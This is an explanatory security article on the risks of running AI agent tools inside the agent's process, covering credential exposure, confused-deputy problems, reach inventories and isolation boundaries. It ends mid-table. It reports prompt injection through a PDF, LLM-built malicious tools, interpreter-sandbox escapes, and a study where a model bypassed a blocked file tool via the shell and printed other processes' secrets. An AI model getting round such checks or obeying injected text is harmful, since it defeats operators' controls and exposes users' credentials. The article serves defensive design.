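# Running AI Agent Tools in the Agent's Own Process: Credential Exposure, Lateral Movement and Resource Exhaustion

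## What a tool shares with the agent when both run in one process

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose and call tools, in a loop, to carry out a task. A tool is code that the agent can call to act or fetch information, such as a database query, a file parser or a function that sends an email. In many agents, the tools are ordinary functions that run inside the agent's own operating-system process. This arrangement, called shared-process execution, is the simplest to build, but it gives every tool access to the agent's permissions, network connections, memory, processor time and credentials (secrets that grant access to a system, such as API keys, tokens and passwords), whether or not the tool needs them.

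*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source assistants like OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own machine and accepts third-party extensions. It reports that in many of them, the model, the agent's core, its tools and its file access share one "application-level trust domain". The program may contain checks, but often no lower layer enforces them. A fault in one tool can therefore expose another tool's credentials, give access to other systems (lateral movement), or use up memory and processor time until unrelated work fails (resource exhaustion).

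A hypothetical company runs a customer-support agent and its 12 tools in one Python process with a memory limit of 4 GiB. The process holds 10 credentials and serves 40 concurrent sessions. One tool looks up orders in a database, another issues refunds through a payment provider, and a third extracts text from files that customers attach to their messages.

### The agent loop

The model only takes in and produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) lists constraining execution and ordering steps among the harness's jobs, so the harness also implements any decision about isolating tools.

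*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, calls tools. The harness sends the model a prompt and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. A request contains the tool's name, its arguments as a string of JSON (a plain-text data format), and an identifier. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt under the same identifier, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, and a single turn of conversation can include hundreds of calls.

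Making a function available to this loop takes very little work. In *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, the developer writes a typed Python function and puts the marker `@tool` above it. The marker converts the function's signature and documentation into the schema that the model receives. A dispatcher then matches names to code. For the support agent it could be as short as this:

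```python
TOOLS = {"read_attachment": read_attachment,
         "lookup_order": lookup_order,
         "issue_refund": issue_refund}   # and nine more

def dispatch(call):
    arguments = json.loads(call["arguments"])
    return TOOLS[call["name"]](**arguments)
```

The last line is a plain function call. It does not involve the operating system, which has no record that a tool has started.

### What one call can touch

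Suppose a customer attaches a PDF. The model emits a call to `read_attachment` with the file's path, the dispatcher calls the function, and the function passes the file to a third-party parsing library. The job needs only that file and some working memory, but the tool's reach, meaning everything it could read, call or use up if its code were hostile, is far larger.

Python modules in the same process share memory, so any function can import the module that holds the payment client and call its methods, or list the objects in memory and search them for secrets. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) observe in *MalTool* that a tool typically cannot see the user's prompt or the record of earlier calls unless the agent passes them as arguments. That limit doesn't apply when the tool runs in the agent's process, because the tool can then reach the conversation as a Python object, along with the other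 39 conversations. The function can also write to this memory. It could replace the entry for `issue_refund` in the dispatcher's table with its own code, and every later refund would go through the replacement. Pirch and colleagues describe the same substitution applied to scripts and programs, where a malicious extension overwrites a helper script or changes the search path for programs, and the agent runs the attacker's version of a trusted tool.

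The tool also shares the agent's environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Developers often use them to pass credentials. If the company does this, one line of Python in the PDF library can read all 10 credentials.

The parser may be able to query the database without the password, because the order-lookup tool keeps an authenticated connection open between calls and any code in the process can send queries through it. The operating system grants file access by user account, and the parser runs under the agent's account, so it can presumably read the configuration files, the logs and other customers' attachments. The parser can also contact any network address the agent can, including internal services that are not exposed to the public internet.

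Everything in the process also shares its processor time and 4 GiB of memory. An even split would give each of the 40 sessions about 102 MiB, but nothing in the process enforces one. A small PDF that expands to several gigabytes on decompression can push the whole process over its limit. The kernel (the core of the operating system) then kills the process, and all 40 sessions end. A slow parser can block other sessions without crashing anything. If the server runs its sessions on a single thread, a parser that loops for 30 seconds on one customer's file leaves the other 39 customers without a response for that time. Both problems can happen by accident, and an attacker could also cause them deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists "unauthorized denial of use" as a category of security violation, alongside unauthorized release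 and modification of information.

### Why developers run tools this way

Developers still run tools in the agent's process because it is convenient. A function there can take and return any Python object. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing agents that keep data between queries, runs each tool either in the agent process or in a short-lived container with no network access, a read-only file system, an unprivileged user and a time limit. A tool in the container exchanges only JSON requests and responses with its host. JSON can carry text and numbers but not an open database connection, a lock or an in-memory cache, so the developer has to rebuild each of these inside the container or do without it.

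Speed is the other usual argument for sharing a process. A Python function call takes well under a microsecond, while a fresh Python interpreter typically needs ten milliseconds or more to start, before it has imported anything. This delay matters less for an agent than for an ordinary web server, since a call to the model often takes seconds. It can still matter if the agent calls a tool hundreds of times in a turn or the tool has heavy libraries to load. Easier debugging may be a better reason to use one process, because a developer can set a breakpoint in the dispatcher, step into the tool and read a single error trace.

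According to Cloudera's *Secure Tool Execution and Development*, the data-platform company's Agent Studio product used to run all tools, including those that users wrote, in a shared runtime. Cloudera calls that model "simple to implement" but acknowledges that it gave tools access to host paths, temporary directories and inherited environment variables. Agent Studio now runs each tool in an isolated environment with a cleaned set of variables.

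### Four places to run a tool

A tool can run as a function in the agent's process, as a child process under the agent's user account, in a separate container or virtual machine, or as a remote service. The table lists what each placement shares with the agent by default.

| Resource | Same process | Child process, same user | Separate container or virtual machine | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
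| Memory and loaded objects | Everything | Nothing, if the child starts as a new program | Nothing | Nothing |
| Environment variables | All | All | Only those the operator sets for it | None |
| Open files and connections | All | Standard input, output and error only (Python's default) | None | Only the connection that carries the call |
| Files open to the user account | All | All | Only directories the operator mounts | None |
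| Network | The agent's | The agent's | Its own interface, often with a route to the same internal addresses | The provider's |
| Memory and processor allowance | The agent's | The agent's, where one limit covers the whole container | Separate from the agent's, though both draw on the same host until the operator sets caps | The provider's |

A child process is the placement most likely to mislead, because it looks isolated but is only partly so. According to the documentation of Python's *subprocess* module, a new process inherits the current environment unless the caller supplies a different one, while Python closes all file descriptors (the handles for open files and connections) except the standard three. The child also runs as the same user unless the caller specifies another. The PDF parser therefore no longer shares the agent's objects or its database connection, but it still receives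 all 10 credentials if they are in the environment.

Passing an empty environment gives only limited protection. On Linux, a process can usually read the starting environment of another process under the same account through the `/proc` file system, and the credentials may also be in a file that the account can open. The memory row also has an exception for Python's separate *multiprocessing* module. On Linux before Python 3.14, the module by default starts a child as a copy of the running agent, including any secrets in memory at that moment.

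The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which a program called an MCP server offers tools to an agent. The server runs either as a local child process or across the network, so it falls under one of the four placements in the table and shares what that column indicates. A sandbox around one tool does not extend to the others. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agent state, describes sandboxing of local tools in general as optional.

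### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A parser's ability to issue refunds matters even if its code never tries to issue one. One reason is that the code might change. The other is a problem older than AI agents, which affects even programs that work exactly as their developers intended.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is the Unix function `open()`. The caller names a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the process runs under. They add that such systems distinguish between accounts, not between individual pieces of running software. The operating system therefore checks requests from all 12 of the support agent's tools against the same account's permissions, even though the company thinks of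 the tools as separate.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of what goes wrong, in a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

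Hardy finds that none of the obvious fixes works. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to give them. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to files there. Checking only for the billing file would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. He attributes the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's permissions. The compiler cannot specify which one a request relies on. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two sources of authority.

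His preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

An agent is a deputy in this sense. The company gives the refund tool a payment key that presumably works for every order, and the customer supplies the order number through the model. If the customer gives someone else's order number, the key works for that order too. Miller and his co-authors point out that the compiler's access was proper and only the purpose was wrong, and the same is true here. The capability remedy carries over fairly well, since `issue_refund` could receive an object that reaches only the current customer's orders instead of a bare order number.

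This guards against mistakes in honest code, but a malicious function in the same Python process can ignore the narrow object and search for the payment client.

Both problems violate Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue for it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, but also because fewer programs need an audit when someone misuses a privilege. With 12 tools and 10 credentials, there are 120 possible pairings. If each credential served exactly one tool, only 10 pairings would be necessary, but running the tools in a shared process would grant the other 110 as well. After a suspicious refund, the company would have to examine all 12 tools and every library they load.

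A companion principle, least common mechanism, warns against any mechanism that many users share, "especially one involving shared variables", because it could pass information between them. A process running forty sessions closely fits that description. A tool that keeps the current customer's name in a global variable can show it to the next customer without any attack. Saltzer and Schroeder offer their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely, and some tools will turn out to be harmless in the agent's process.

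### Malicious, flawed and misused tools

A tool can do harm because someone designed it, or one of its dependencies, to do so. To test how cheaply an attacker could produce such code, Hu and colleagues had language models write tools for 13 malicious behaviours, including hijacking the processor and searching for credentials in the `.env` file, where agents often keep them. An automated verifier checked that each tool worked and differed from earlier ones. The average cost per successful tool ran from about $0.013 to $0.033, depending on the model. They also embedded malicious functions in 5,727 real tools from public directories. Existing detectors, including VirusTotal's malware scanner, missed many malicious tools and raised false alarms on benign ones. Outside the laboratory, VirusTotal reported in February 2026 that it had found hundreds of malicious third-party extensions for OpenClaw,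 according to Pirch and colleagues. The support company wrote its own 12 tools, so it is more likely to be exposed through a malicious release of a library that one of them imports.

Flawed code can have much the same effect as a malicious library, even though nobody at the company or upstream meant any harm. If the PDF library has a bug and a customer sends a file that exploits it, the attacker's instructions run with the parser's access. Flaws are common enough in this kind of software. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw between its release in November 2025 and their paper in May 2026, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. These figures cover the whole project, not just its tools.

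An attacker can misuse a tool that has no bugs. In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads steers the model into actions its operator did not intend. The PDF might contain an instruction in white text to refund a different order, and if the model followed it, `issue_refund` would work as written. Pirch and colleagues therefore treat the model as a completely untrusted component. They judge that making models resistant to such manipulation "seems infeasible in the foreseeable future".

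A process boundary protects against malicious and flawed code only to the extent that it restricts access. A child process with default settings can't access the agent's memory but keeps nearly all of the agent's other access. If the parser runs in a container with no credentials and no network, an attacker who controls it gets one PDF and some processor time. The boundary does almost nothing to prevent misuse, since a refund tool in its own virtual machine, with its own key, still issues a refund when the model calls it. Tools that accept a program as their argument, such as a shell or a code interpreter, are the exception, because an injected instruction can become running code and the tool's isolation determines what that code can reach.

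Even in a sealed container, a compromised parser can steer the model towards another tool, because the parser's output goes back into the prompt. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mix trusted and untrusted data in one shared context, including NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent inside a sandbox. A malicious library can therefore trigger a refund without access to the payment key, and a stronger container around the parser would not prevent it. A refund tool that accepts only the current customer's orders, up to a fixed amount, would at least keep the loss small.

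## Listing what each tool can reach

Before the support company can restrict any of its 12 tools, it has to list what each one can reach and how much of that access it needs. Because the tools share one process, a single list of credentials, files, network destinations and cloud permissions covers what all 12 can reach. The company only has to list separately what each tool needs.

### Taking the inventory

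The list of tools should come from the running agent's dispatcher, since plugins and MCP servers can add tools at startup that aren't in the design documents. The developer then finds the packages each tool loads, directly or through other packages. In Python, a quick way is to import one tool's module alone in a fresh interpreter, call the tool on a sample input and print `sys.modules`. The sample call matters because some libraries import others only when a function first runs. Repeating this for all 12 tools shows how many of them load each package, and therefore how far one malicious release could spread.

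Credentials take longer to find because they can be in several kinds of place. Environment variables are the easiest to check. Running `sorted(os.environ)` inside the agent lists their names without printing the values. Checking from outside through `/proc/<pid>/environ` is less reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ring-0 by Default*, a study of coding agents, that this file is a snapshot taken when the program starts, so it omits values the program assigns later. Many Python agents read their keys from a `.env` file after they start, and an outside check would miss those keys.

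Credential files are the next item on the list. OpenClaw publishes a map of where its credentials are stored, which shows how scattered they can be. The WhatsApp login has its own JSON file. The Telegram token can be in the configuration, an environment variable or a separate file. Each agent has a file of logins for model providers, an optional file holds general secrets, and a separate file holds older OAuth tokens for import. Session transcripts are also on disk, where any process with access to the file system can read them, so a key pasted into a conversation belongs on the list too.

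An authenticated client in memory, such as the support agent's open database connection, also counts as a credential.

The developer can list readable files by running `find / -type f -readable` under the agent's account. The output will be long and mostly harmless program code. The entries worth recording are configuration, logs, other customers' attachments and any directory the operator mounts from the host. Sockets need a separate check because write access to Docker's control socket usually gives control of the whole machine.

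The network part of the inventory needs two lists. The first is the agent's open connections, which a command such as `ss -tnp` shows. A hostile tool could open others, so the second should list the internal services that accept a test connection from inside the container. The metadata service's address should have its own entry, because code inside a cloud machine can use the service to obtain that machine's cloud credentials, even if no secret is stored anywhere. The inventory should also record what the cloud role permits, since the role's name gives little indication of this.

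The last step is to mark which of these things each tool needs. Removing a credential from a test copy of the agent and then running each tool is a better way to decide than reading the code, where it is easy to mark too much as needed. A tool that still works didn't need the credential, at least for the cases the tests cover.

### The support agent's reach table

The table gives the result for the support agent. The credential needs are invented, and the last column is 10 minus the number of credentials each tool needs.

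| Tool | Credentials it needs | Files and destinations it needs | Credentials it can reach but does not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_attachment` | None | One attachment | 10 |
| `check_return_window` | None | None | 10 |
| `lookup_order` | Orders database | Orders database | 9 |
| `issue_refund` | Payments, orders database | Payment provider, orders database | 8 |
| `track_parcel` | Carrier, orders database | Carrier, orders database | 8 |
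| `lookup_customer` | Customer records | Customer-record system | 9 |
| `update_address` | Customer records | Customer-record system | 9 |
| `send_email` | Email, customer records | Email provider, customer-record system | 8 |
| `open_ticket` | Ticketing | Ticket system | 9 |
| `search_help` | Search index, model provider | Search service, model provider | 8 |
| `translate_message` | Translation | Translation provider | 9 |
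| `save_attachment` | Cloud role | One attachment, storage service, metadata service | 9 |

(`search_help` needs the model provider's key because it converts the customer's question into a list of numbers that the search index can compare with its articles.)

Each of the 12 tools can reach all 10 credentials, which makes 120 pairs of tool and credential. The tools need only 14 of these, so the other 106 are excess access. The two tools at the top need no credentials. One of them is the PDF parser, which handles files from strangers and is probably the easiest of the 12 to attack.

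Even the 14 necessary pairs can be too broad. `lookup_customer` only reads customer records, but it uses the same token as `update_address`, so it can also change them. A more careful inventory would list the operations each credential allows separately and show which credentials are shared by several tools. If the company has to revoke the orders-database password after an incident in `track_parcel`, refunds and order lookups also stop until it issues a new one.

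### How the risk compounds

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of getting hostile code to run in any given tool, and that each tool is compromised independently of the others. Both inputs are invented. The chance that none of the 12 tools is compromised in a year is 0.98^12, or 78.5%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 21.5%. In the shared process, any compromise gives the attacker all 10 credentials. If each credential is counted at most once a year, the expected number of exposures is 10 × 0.215, or about 2.15 a year.

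If each tool holds only the credentials it needs and the boundaries between tools work, each of the 14 necessary pairs adds at most 0.02, for a total of at most 0.28. The exact figure is slightly lower, because an attacker who compromises both `lookup_order` and `track_parcel` gets the same database password twice.

Separation therefore cuts the expected exposures by a factor of nearly eight, but it hardly changes how often the company has an incident. Ten of the 12 tools hold at least one credential, so the chance that at least one credential is exposed in a given year is still 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. A year with an incident exposes about 1.5 credentials on average, compared with all 10 in the shared process.

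Giving every tool the same 2% is unrealistic, and in this example it understates the benefit of separation. If the parser's chance is 10% and the rest stay at 2%, expected exposures in the shared process rise from 2.15 to 2.79. The separated design stays at 0.28 because the parser holds no credentials. The calculation also treats all credentials as equal, although losing the payment key would presumably do much more harm than losing the search key. A company using this method for a real decision should weight each credential by what it can do.

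The assumption that tools are compromised independently is harder to defend, because tools in one agent tend to load the same framework, HTTP client and logging package. A malicious release of any of these would compromise every tool that loads it. Attackers have already compromised LiteLLM, a package many agents use to call models. The next table keeps each tool's total risk at 2% but attributes part of it to a single library that all 12 tools load.

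| Share of each tool's risk that comes from the common library | Expected exposures a year, shared process | Expected exposures a year, separated tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.28 |
| Half | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Nine tenths | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the library accounts for all of the risk, separating the tools gains nothing, because every credential has at least one holder that loads the library. The gap between shared and separate processes closes mostly because the figure for the shared process falls, as 12 separate chances of a compromise become one. If the library accounts for half of the risk, separation still gives about a fivefold reduction, so the library has to dominate the risk before it removes most of the gain.

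These averages don't show the chance of losing all 10 credentials in one year. With independent tools, that would almost never happen in a separated deployment. But if the common library has a 1% chance of compromise, the chance of a total loss is at least 1%, however well the boundaries work. Building 12 containers from one image doesn't help, because each container gets a copy of the library. Installing only the packages that each container's tool imports would help. For example, `check_return_window` does date arithmetic and needs only Python's standard library.

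### Function tools and OpenClaw's plugins

Developers often run tools in the agent's process without choosing to, because common agent frameworks work that way. LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK both let a developer turn a Python function into a tool by adding a short marker above it, much as UniACE does. The function ordinarily runs in the process that called it. Frameworks change quickly, so the installed version is worth checking, which a developer can do by printing `os.getpid()` from the agent and from inside the tool. If the two numbers match, the tool can reach everything the agent can.

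OpenClaw uses the same arrangement and documents it unusually explicitly. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, native plugins run inside the Gateway, the system's central long-running process, with no sandbox and the same trust as the core code. A bug in a plugin can crash the Gateway, and a malicious plugin can run arbitrary code inside it.

OpenClaw treats this as a decision about trust, not a flaw. Its security policy puts plugins in the "trusted computing base", the set of components that the whole system's security depends on. Under the policy, an installed plugin has the same trust as any local code on the machine. Plugins are therefore expected to be able to read environment variables and run commands, and anyone reporting a vulnerability has to show that something bypassed a boundary.

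This policy is based on the assumption that each Gateway has one trusted operator, who decides what to install. The argument is reasonable for a personal assistant, because the person who installs the plugin also owns the machine and the credentials, and takes the same risk with every other program they install.

GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) covers plugins' ability to run system commands and describes the matter as a clarification of the project's trust boundary. The entry still classes it as command injection, with a severity of 5.3 out of 10, and advises users to upgrade. A company that relies on an automated scanner would probably see an ordinary medium-severity flaw and assume that the upgrade had fixed it, even though plugins remain trusted code in the agent's process.

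The other case, in Vulners' *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR OpenClaw*, did involve a bypass. OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from a folder in the current workspace, so a plugin in a malicious repository could run code as soon as a user cloned the repository and started OpenClaw there. The plugin had no more power than any other, but the operator had never agreed to install it.

Much depends on the operator's consent, so it matters how much the operator knows when giving it. OpenClaw's allowlist checks a plugin's identifier, not where its code came from. If the operator enables a workspace plugin with the same identifier as a bundled one, the workspace plugin replaces the bundled one. The developers intend this as a convenience for local testing.

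Consent to a tool also has to cover its later versions. In *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, Kapner (2026) explains that plug-ins for Anthropic's coding agent similarly get full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables. He points out that the user is trusting the plug-in developer's whole release pipeline, and that a compromise anywhere in it affects every machine that installs or updates the plug-in.

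OpenClaw scans plugins for dangerous code before installation and blocks critical findings by default. It also advises operators to pin exact versions and inspect the unpacked code. Such scans have limits, though. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes the project's scanner for skills (packages of instructions and optional scripts) as a line-by-line check for patterns such as code that both reads environment variables and uses the network. Hu and colleagues found that existing detectors missed many malicious tools, so a clean scan is weak evidence of safety.

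Skills should go in the inventory too. OpenClaw's developers consider bundles of skills safer than native plugins because OpenClaw treats them mostly as content and does not load them into the process as code. The Cloud Security Alliance still rates a malicious skill as a critical threat because its code runs with the agent's permissions and can access credentials. The two assessments are compatible because a script that the agent runs through its shell is outside the Gateway's memory but can still read most of the same files.

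The support company can't rely on OpenClaw's justification, because its agent serves 40 strangers at once. OpenClaw tells operators to treat people who can message the same tool-enabled agent as sharing its authority to use tools. It does not support sharing one Gateway among users who distrust each other. It recommends separate Gateways and credentials for them, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts. The company also has no one who deliberately decided to trust each new release of the PDF library.

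### What coding agents pass to their helpers

*Ring-0 by Default* gives a more systematic account of what agents pass on. Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, in which the operating system's kernel runs. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as memory limits and file permissions, and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. They classed 65 as missing. They based most of the classifications on documentation and their own analysis, but tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three command-line coding agents.

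Every test ran in a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, to show whether the agent's software would block an action regardless of what the model did. In others, a real model made the decisions. These runs used the same model for all three products, and each was repeated five times.

They conclude that the agents have no credential isolation. Every tool subprocess, sub-agent (an agent that the first one starts for part of a task) and MCP server inherits the credentials, and any process under the same user account can read them. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

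The best-supported finding is that one process can read another's secrets. In the scripted runs, a process could read the environment variables of another process under the same account in all three products. Asked to read such a secret, the real model printed the value in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the value every time before printing it. The paper attributes this difference to the model's behaviour, since nothing in Gemini CLI prevented the read. Five runs is a small sample, and by the paper's calculation, five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

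The sub-agent test covered file permissions but not credentials. In all 45 runs, across nine combinations of product and permission mode, a sub-agent could write outside the agent's working directory if and only if its parent could. It would be surprising if credentials worked differently.

The same experiments are a reason to record what the process can reach rather than the limits written into each tool. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the working directory, even in the most permissive mode. But in all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Similarly, the built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three products. A check inside `read_attachment` would have the same weakness, because code that an attacker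 runs in the process can bypass it.

### What a local MCP server receives

Li and colleagues did not test whether Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers inherit the agent's credentials, and the official software development kits (SDKs) are safer on this point than their paper suggests. Python would normally pass all of the agent's environment variables to a local server, but the MCP SDK for Python has a function that builds a smaller default environment containing only variables described as "safe to inherit".

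The TypeScript SDK does the same. In the copy of its code in Glama's *Codebase MCP*, the server receives `HOME`, `LOGNAME`, `PATH`, `SHELL`, `TERM` and `USER` on Unix systems. According to a comment in the code, the list was inspired by the default behaviour of `sudo`, the standard command for running a program as another user. The code also skips any value that contains a shell function, which it treats as a security risk.

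Codex CLI, one of the three products that Li and colleagues tested, has a similar filter. Its developers explain in the notes to a code change, *feat: update McpClient::new_stdio_client() to accept an env*, that people often keep API keys in their environment, and that a server should receive a key only when the user has configured it to. They say they took the idea from Claude Code. If the support company moved `translate_message` to a local MCP server with these defaults, the server would start without any of the 10 credentials, and the company would have to pass it the translation key explicitly.

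The filter is easy to undo. A developer who can't work out why a server fails to start may pass it all of `os.environ`, including every key. Even an intact filter has the same limits as an empty environment. A server running under the agent's account can usually still read the agent's starting variables through `/proc` or open the `.env` file.

The filter is still worth having because it stops a non-malicious server from accidentally leaking keys that were filtered out, for example by writing its environment to an error log. It does little against a hostile server. For every credential in the starting environment or in a file the agent's account can read, the inventory should therefore give a local MCP server running under that account the same entry as a function in the agent's process.

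## Deciding where each tool should run

With the reach table complete, the support company can choose an isolation boundary for each tool. An isolation boundary is a limit that something outside the tool's code enforces, such as the operating system, a language runtime or a separate machine. The options, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

- restrictions inside the Python interpreter
- a child process with a cleaned environment
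- a separate user account with limits on files and system calls
- a container
- a container with its own user-space kernel (gVisor)
- a small virtual machine, or microVM, such as Firecracker.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, has no fixed place in this order because its strength depends on the program that hosts it.

### Restrictions inside the interpreter

The lightest option is to run the code in the agent's process and limit what it may do there. smolagents, Hugging Face's library for agents that act by writing Python, does this with its local executor, a purpose-built interpreter. The interpreter imports only the modules on the developer's list and stops after a set number of operations. It needs no new process and hardly any extra memory.

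Restricting Python code inside the agent's own interpreter is weak protection because the code shares that interpreter with objects it must not reach, such as a payment client. Python objects link to other objects. A value links to its class, a class to its parent classes, and a function to the global variables of the module that defined it. Code that starts from one harmless object can often follow these links to the payment client. The executor has to block every such route, and missing one is enough to let the code escape.

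Researchers have found several omissions in smolagents. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an escape from version 1.14.0 through modules and functions that the executor had approved. GitLab lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) covers a second escape, through the specially named attributes that expose a Python object's internals. The attacker had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the fix for the second escape was incomplete.

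Hugging Face now describes its local executor more cautiously. An early version of its tutorial *Secure code execution* called the executor "designed for security" but "not watertight", giving the example of an approved image library that the model could use to fill the disk with saved pictures. The current reference, *Python code executors*, says the local executor is "not a security sandbox" and directs developers to a remote executor for untrusted code.

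Lengthening the list of approved imports makes the restriction weaker still. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* advises against it and recommends limiting the model's throwaway Python to tasks such as logic, maths and text handling, with a dedicated tool for anything that accesses a database or the internet. Used that way, the executor is a reasonable guard against a model's accidental mistakes. It doesn't protect the support agent's PDF parser, because it checks the code that the model writes, not the libraries behind a tool.

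### Limits that the operating system enforces

A child process has its own memory, but if it runs under the agent's user account, it can usually still find the agent's credentials in `/proc` or the `.env` file, even when it starts with an empty environment. The agent can block access through `/proc` by marking itself non-dumpable, a Linux setting that stops other processes under the same account from reading its memory and starting environment. Apache Airflow, a scheduler for data-processing jobs, applies this setting to its supervisor process before starting each task. The setting does not protect files such as `.env`, and the child can still kill the agent or contact any address the agent can.

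The channel that returns results to the agent needs as much care as the child process itself. Python's *multiprocessing* module passes objects between processes in a format called pickle, and reading a pickle can run code in the process that reads it. A compromised child process, container or virtual machine that returns pickles could therefore take over the agent. Hugging Face warns of this risk for smolagents' remote executors, which accept only JSON by default.

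A child process with no further isolation suits reviewed tools that tend to crash or leak memory. If the child runs under a separate user account, ordinary file permissions can also protect the `.env` file, the logs and other customers' attachments. For finer control on Linux, seccomp rejects chosen system calls (a program's requests to the kernel), and Landlock lets a process give up access to files and network ports without administrator rights.

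*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that combines the two controls without needing administrator rights, container images or a separate account. The tool passed all ten of its developers' checks, which included denying reads outside the permitted directories, refusing connections to unlisted hosts and stopping a process that exceeded its memory cap. The checks were fixed cases that the developers chose, and none involved an attacker trying to break out. The threat model also excludes kernel flaws. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from many tenants.

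Sandlock is still attractive for an existing agent because it requires little rebuilding. A long-running MCP server can start each tool call as a child process with its own rules, without changing the agent's loop. The main work is finding the temporary directories that each tool needs. Sandlock also requires Linux 6.12 or later, and it does not start on older kernels rather than applying a weaker policy.

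A container gives the tool its own view of the file system, network and process list, and the kernel can cap its memory and processor time. The tool starts with only the files and variables that the operator supplies. However, all containers on a host share its kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug reachable from one container therefore affects all of them, and describes a system that runs each agent job in its own microVM for this reason.

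Container products also differ in their defaults. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) examined five products for running AI-written code on one Linux server. Daytona, the only one built on ordinary containers, had no system-call filter on any of the container threads they inspected. Docker normally applies such a filter, but the company should check that its own setup has one. With a filter in place, a plain container suits tools that hold a credential but handle only simple, structured data, as most of the support agent's 12 tools do.

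### gVisor, microVMs and WebAssembly

gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This program handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of its own to the host kernel. A microVM instead gives the tool a complete kernel of its own and relies on the processor's virtualization hardware to separate it from the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's filter allowed its program 84 different system calls to the host, while Firecracker's allowed 55.

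A microVM isn't better on every measure. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also listed 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on and counted how many were reachable from inside each sandbox.

| Product | Type of boundary | Exploit-related features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 |
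| Daytona | Container | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 |

The last three rows don't mean that those microVMs are as weak as a container, because an attacker who can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and one who takes over a microVM's own kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, and their work covers a single operator running untrusted code, not attacks between tenants.

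How quickly a product adopts security fixes may matter more than the type of isolation boundary it uses. The default Firecracker build in self-hosted E2B was 399 days old when checked.

A WebAssembly module can run inside the agent's own process, but it has a separate block of memory and can call only the functions that its host provides. IronClaw, a security-focused alternative to OpenClaw, runs tools this way when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through an MCP server. Pirch and colleagues tried five sandboxing attacks on IronClaw. Four failed, including attempts to read environment variables and collect stored credentials, but the fifth changed the agent's configuration.

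If the runtime has a bug, or a host function does too much, an attacker can get from the module into the process running it. n8n, an open-source workflow automation platform, used to run users' Python in Pyodide, a WebAssembly build of the Python interpreter. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* describes a bypass that let users run commands on the host with n8n's privileges. Pyodide lets Python and JavaScript call each other, and a bridge like this can undo WebAssembly's memory isolation. WebAssembly works best for small calculations that need few host functions and are written in a language that compiles to it directly, such as Rust. A Python tool whose libraries contain compiled code may need considerable porting.

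### What the boundaries cost

In *Nanvix*, Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) timed several of these boundaries on one 20-core server. They started a small web server 1,000 times under each and measured the time from sending a request to receiving the first response. They also measured the round-trip time once the web server was running.

| Boundary | Median start | Slowest 1% of starts, at least | Median round trip when running |
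|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3.3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
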